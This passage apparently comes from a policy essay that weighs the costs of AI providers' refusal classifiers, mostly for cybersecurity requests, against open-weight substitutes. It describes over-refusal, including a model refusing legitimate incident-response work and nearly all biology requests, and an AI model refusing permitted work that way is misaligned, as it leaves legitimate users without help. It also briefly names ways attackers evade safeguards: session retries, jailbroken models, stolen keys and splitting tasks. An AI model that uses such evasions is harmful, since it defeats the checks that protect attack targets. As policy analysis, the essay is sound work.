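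The share of users who leave doesn't change the total loss in this example, because each user adds 0.5 whether they stay or leave. A provider that tracks only cancellations would miss the losses of users who stay. The provider also has a commercial reason, which the formula omits, to care about departures, and much less reason to care about harm to a departed company's customers.

Good substitutes reduce the harm a block does as well as its benefit. If switching became very easy, with k = 0.05, the harm would fall from 500 to 455. That 45-unit reduction is small compared with the 320 units of benefit lost when the attackers' substitute improved.

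The formula overstates the benefit of blocking because it assumes that every malicious user encounters the block. If half of them avoid it by claiming to be authorised, the benefit falls from 600 to 300, which is less than the cost.

It also leaves out what a provider learns by watching attackers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that information about sophisticated attackers could be lost as they stop using hosted models. Much of what the public knows about AI-assisted espionage comes from user accounts whose activity a provider could read. Blocking a spy who then moves to a private server prevents a little harm now, but the provider may be unable to see the spy's next campaign.

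### How good are the substitutes?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones in hacking by four to seven months, based on 70 short tasks and simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, makes a separate estimate using an index of hacking ability. The table adds UK AISI's later result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the lag calculated from release dates.

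| Open-weight model | Roughly matched | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | The best hosted models of the time | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three newer simulated networks | 4–5 months |

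UK AISI is less confident in the network results because it had few networks to test on and couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be a little shorter. The institute warns against applying the figures to anything but hacking.

A lag in months doesn't give a single value of c, because c depends on how hard the task is. The hacker in Addis Ababa needed only routine skills, and Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same work with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine. For work like that, c is close to 1. The gap was wide on harder tasks in July. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

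At the highest level of capability, c may still be near zero. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network has fairly strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. The institute switched off both Astra models' cyber safeguards for the test. An attacker blocked by those safeguards in the public versions has no known open-weight model that could do the same job, at least for some months.

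This supports different policies for different requests to the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to block an unknown user who wants to run an autonomous attack on a well-defended network, but little reason to block one who wants help reading malware, since GLM-5.2 could already help with that in July.

### Do attackers switch?

Attackers certainly use open models, but nobody has published the share who switched because of a refusal. The best recent evidence of this use is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine hacking software built for authorised testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

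The resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so some attackers are apparently willing to pay and break the law when they could have downloaded an open model instead. For them, c must be well below 1, or the hosted model must be much more convenient.

Anthropic found the same demand among criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, who stole companies' API keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key lets an attacker avoid identity checks and account bans, but not classifiers. Anthropic now requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to replace their keys weekly, which would have limited the use of that stolen key to seven days.

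Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that his firm tracks dozens of groups that hand decisions to AI agents. Many make do with older open models such as DeepSeek, and if a model refuses, they start a new session and try again. In an attack on a health-care organisation in Argentina, the hacker gave an agent a target and almost no instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw in a database. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) adds that underground markets now sell jailbroken models, whose safeguards someone has already bypassed.

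Attackers may choose open-weight models as much for their price as to avoid refusals. In UK AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal who attacks thousands of small companies would want the cheapest model that works, even if Claude never refused a request. Attackers, like drug companies and law firms, can leave for several reasons at once, and an attacker who had already left because of price isn't among the M users whom a block could stop.

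The NCSC's report is also relevant to h. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The agency believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. The attacks are also noisy enough for defenders to spot, although stealthier tools may come.

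That evidence supports Ng on routine hacking, where the substitute is good and ordinary precautions work. It is less informative about the rare attack on a power grid, which could do more harm than thousands of break-ins at small firms. Refusals also aren't the main reason attackers are ahead. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's David Chismon warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He explained that automated defence is still too immature to rely on, a problem that looser refusals wouldn't fix.

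### Other fields

Anthropic's caution is easier to defend in biology, where h could be thousands of deaths, so even a small chance of stopping one person may justify refusing many legitimate requests. But the same reasoning could justify refusing nearly all biology requests, as Fable 5 did at launch. A provider that relies on this reasoning should be able to say which requests an open model can't already answer.

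Refusing to summarise a court judgment about a rape, or to write a murder scene for a novel, prevents almost no harm, whoever asks. Because h is near zero, a block has almost no benefit to weigh against its drawbacks, whether or not open models are available.

Every provider should refuse requests for stories that sexualise children, even if the formula shows little benefit in refusing. Open models will write these stories, so m × c might be close to 1. But the formula includes only consequences, and "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for producing such material oneself.

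### Rating a request by its content

The AI security company Irregular has proposed a way to decide which security requests to refuse (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*). Experts rate each request on five properties and ignore what the user says about their purpose.

| Property | What the experts judge | Range |
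|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user meant to attack | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer would demonstrate | Non-expert to ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential |
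| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such requests | Almost never to routinely |

A series of examples illustrates the first property. A model that scans a company's code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Scanning the code for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, and writing an exploit for each one contributes a meaningful amount. If the model also searches the internet for vulnerable targets and runs the exploits against them, it has carried out nearly the entire attack.

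The framework responds to inconsistent refusals in current models. The researchers wrote two versions of a request to download every file in a company's cloud storage whose name suggested a password, and then delete the activity logs. Only the introduction differed, yet three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. The experts rated both versions the same: a meaningful contribution to an attack, medium risk, little defensive benefit and low legitimate use.

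Small technical details can change the ratings. Making a program start automatically on a Windows computer is a common administrative job. Doing it on a Cisco network device is rarer and harder, and it is more dangerous because such devices are worse at detecting intruders. Older classifications of attack techniques put both tasks in the same category.

A provider then turns the ratings into a rule. The strictest example allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, which gives this example, acknowledges that it would probably block many useful defensive requests. Applied to all traffic, the rule would also block a request to convert a folder of photographs to another format, because the experts rated that request as having negligible defensive benefit. A provider would therefore have to pick out the security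 requests before applying the rule.

A more moderate rule would probably have allowed Hugging Face's investigation. The experts rated the defensive benefit of a similar task, searching a traffic log for signs of intrusion, as "significant." The attack log was full of exploit code, but the engineers wanted an explanation of that code, not a new exploit. A rule based on what the answer would accomplish can distinguish between the two, provided the classifier has also learned the difference.

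Experts rated requests for the framework by hand and sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much experience it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. A provider would need software to rate millions of requests a day. The ratings also apply to one message at a time, so an attacker can divide an operation into harmless-looking pieces. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as an example. They present the ratings as organised expert judgement and don't report a trial in which a provider used them and wrongly refused fewer people.

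Ignoring stated purpose also has a drawback, because it discards useful information. If someone says he is robbing a hospital, no provider should help him, even if the same request would be fine from an auditor. A sensible policy could use the five ratings for most requests and still refuse anyone who declares a criminal aim.

The main omission is that none of the five properties covers whether an open model could do the job instead. Technical complexity comes closest, since simple answers may, according to the paper, add little to what an internet search provides. A provider could fill the gap by regularly running a sample of its blocked requests through the best open models and having experts compare the answers with its own model's. If the open model does as well, the provider needs some other justification for the block.

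If every company treats its competitors' laxity as permission, they risk a race to the bottom. The risk is smaller for a hosted service than for a developer releasing weights, because a hosted provider that regrets loosening a rule can restore it the next day, while Z.ai can't do so for the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

### Fallback or a block?

When a classifier flags a request, sending it to a weaker model often does less damage than refusing it, because a legitimate user still gets some help and has less reason to leave. Malicious users get some help too, so the choice depends on how useful the weaker model is to them.

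Suppose the weaker model is half as useful to an attacker as the strong one, and that attackers who would have switched still do. Suppose also that fallback cuts the loss to each remaining legitimate user from 0.5 to 0.2 and cuts the share who leave from 30% to 10%. The last pair of rows covers a severe risk such as a biological weapon, with h = 1,000, m = 0.2 and c = 0.3. These numbers are invented too.

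| Situation | Policy | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair substitutes (m = 0.5, c = 0.8) | Block | 600 | 500 | +100 |
| | Fallback | 350 | 230 | +120 |
| Good substitutes (m = 0.8, c = 0.9) | Block | 280 | 500 | −220 |
| | Fallback | 180 | 230 | −50 |
| Severe harm, poor substitutes | Block | 9,400 | 500 | +8,900 |
| | Fallback | 5,400 | 230 | +5,170 |

Fallback does better in the first two situations and much worse in the third, where partly useful help to one attacker outweighs any amount of convenience. When users have good substitutes, even fallback does more harm than it prevents, and the provider would do better to let the strong model answer.

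Providers could use this lag to choose the weaker model. If GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, then letting Opus 4.6 answer a flagged security request gives attackers little that they couldn't get from GLM-5.2, and Anthropic can still monitor the conversation. A provider could move to a stronger fallback model as open models improve. But the fallback model has to answer these requests, and Opus often refused Hugging Face's.

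### Reducing the damage from mistakes

Other policies deal with the mistakes that any classifier will make. Each one could reduce L, v or r in the cost formula.

| Policy | What it could reduce | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Published error rates | The number of legitimate users affected (L) | Specialists whose refusals disappear in an average |
| Appeals | Repeated losses from the same mistake (v) | Users who can wait |
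| Emergency access | Losses when hours matter (v) | Incident responders and hospitals |
| Settings by profession | The number of legitimate users affected (L) | Organisations with known staff and predictable work |
| Safeguards for those who leave | Harm after departure (r) | The departing company's own users |

Error rates are the easiest place to start, because providers already collect most of the data. A useful report would give, for each field, the share of legitimate requests that the classifier stopped and the share of stopped requests that were legitimate. The two can differ widely. The hypothetical fiction service's guard flagged only 1% of harmless messages, but about eleven of every twelve messages it flagged were harmless. That share of mistaken flags may be acceptable for requests about nerve agents but not for requests for a one-line security fix.

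Publishing which attacks get through would help attackers choose their targets, so providers could share that data with a government institute and publish only how often they wrongly refuse legitimate users. An outside body should also hold a private set of test requests, because a provider could otherwise improve its figures by relabelling doubtful requests as harmful.

An appeal should get the user an answer as well as improve a future classifier. In the fastest version, a slower, more careful model automatically reviews the request while the user waits, and people handle the remaining cases. It would help to tell users why a request was refused. Someone who learns that the problem was running an exploit, not explaining it, can drop that step and continue. Attackers would use the same explanations to test the policy's limits, so a provider might limit appeals per account and give detailed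 reasons only to identified customers.

Appeals and a two-day wait for verification are too slow for an intrusion in progress. Many hospitals let a doctor open a restricted patient record in an emergency and justify it afterwards, which they call breaking the glass. A provider could offer registered organisations similar access that starts at once, lasts perhaps 72 hours and leads to a compulsory review.

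Criminals would certainly invent emergencies to get emergency access. Worse, an intruder who already controls a company's network might request it in the company's name. The provider could confirm the request by phoning someone the company had named in advance. It could also bar the model from running anything on a network and limit it to reading logs, analysing malware and suggesting repairs, which was the only kind of help Hugging Face needed.

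Refusal settings based on profession are attractive for hospitals and courts, which can vouch for their staff. A court's account could allow faithful summaries of violent evidence, and a hospital's could allow questions about how poisons work. The setting has to be tied to the organisation's account, because anyone can claim a profession in a message. Linder and colleagues suggest their framework could define a separate policy for each level of verification.

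A profession is still a rough guide to what someone needs. The engineer who wanted to fix his own product wasn't a security professional, and a novelist has no licence to show. Refusal settings based on task would cover more people. Linder and colleagues raise the possibility of letting a model advise on an action that it won't carry out. Providers could allow this for everyone. It would be safer in security, where carrying out the attack is often much of the work, than in biology, where the advice may be the dangerous part.

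Some users will leave whatever the provider does, but the provider can still reduce the resulting harm. It could publish guard models, sample policies and the tests it uses on its own service, as OpenAI has begun to do. In the first example, cutting r from 0.3 to 0.1 would save 60 units, far less than a better classifier would, partly because only 300 of the 1,000 users leave. Downloadable guards also miss many attacks, and a careless company may not install one.

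The benefit would be larger for a public role-play service, where weak safeguards could hurt thousands of people who never chose the model. A provider has little commercial reason to help a departing customer this way, but it would have more if it supported partial exits. If Anthropic let deployers name their own open model as a fallback, a hospital could send that model the few questions Claude refuses and keep paying for Claude for everything else. Developers can already build this themselves, so Anthropic would give up little control by supporting it, and it could supply a tested guard too.
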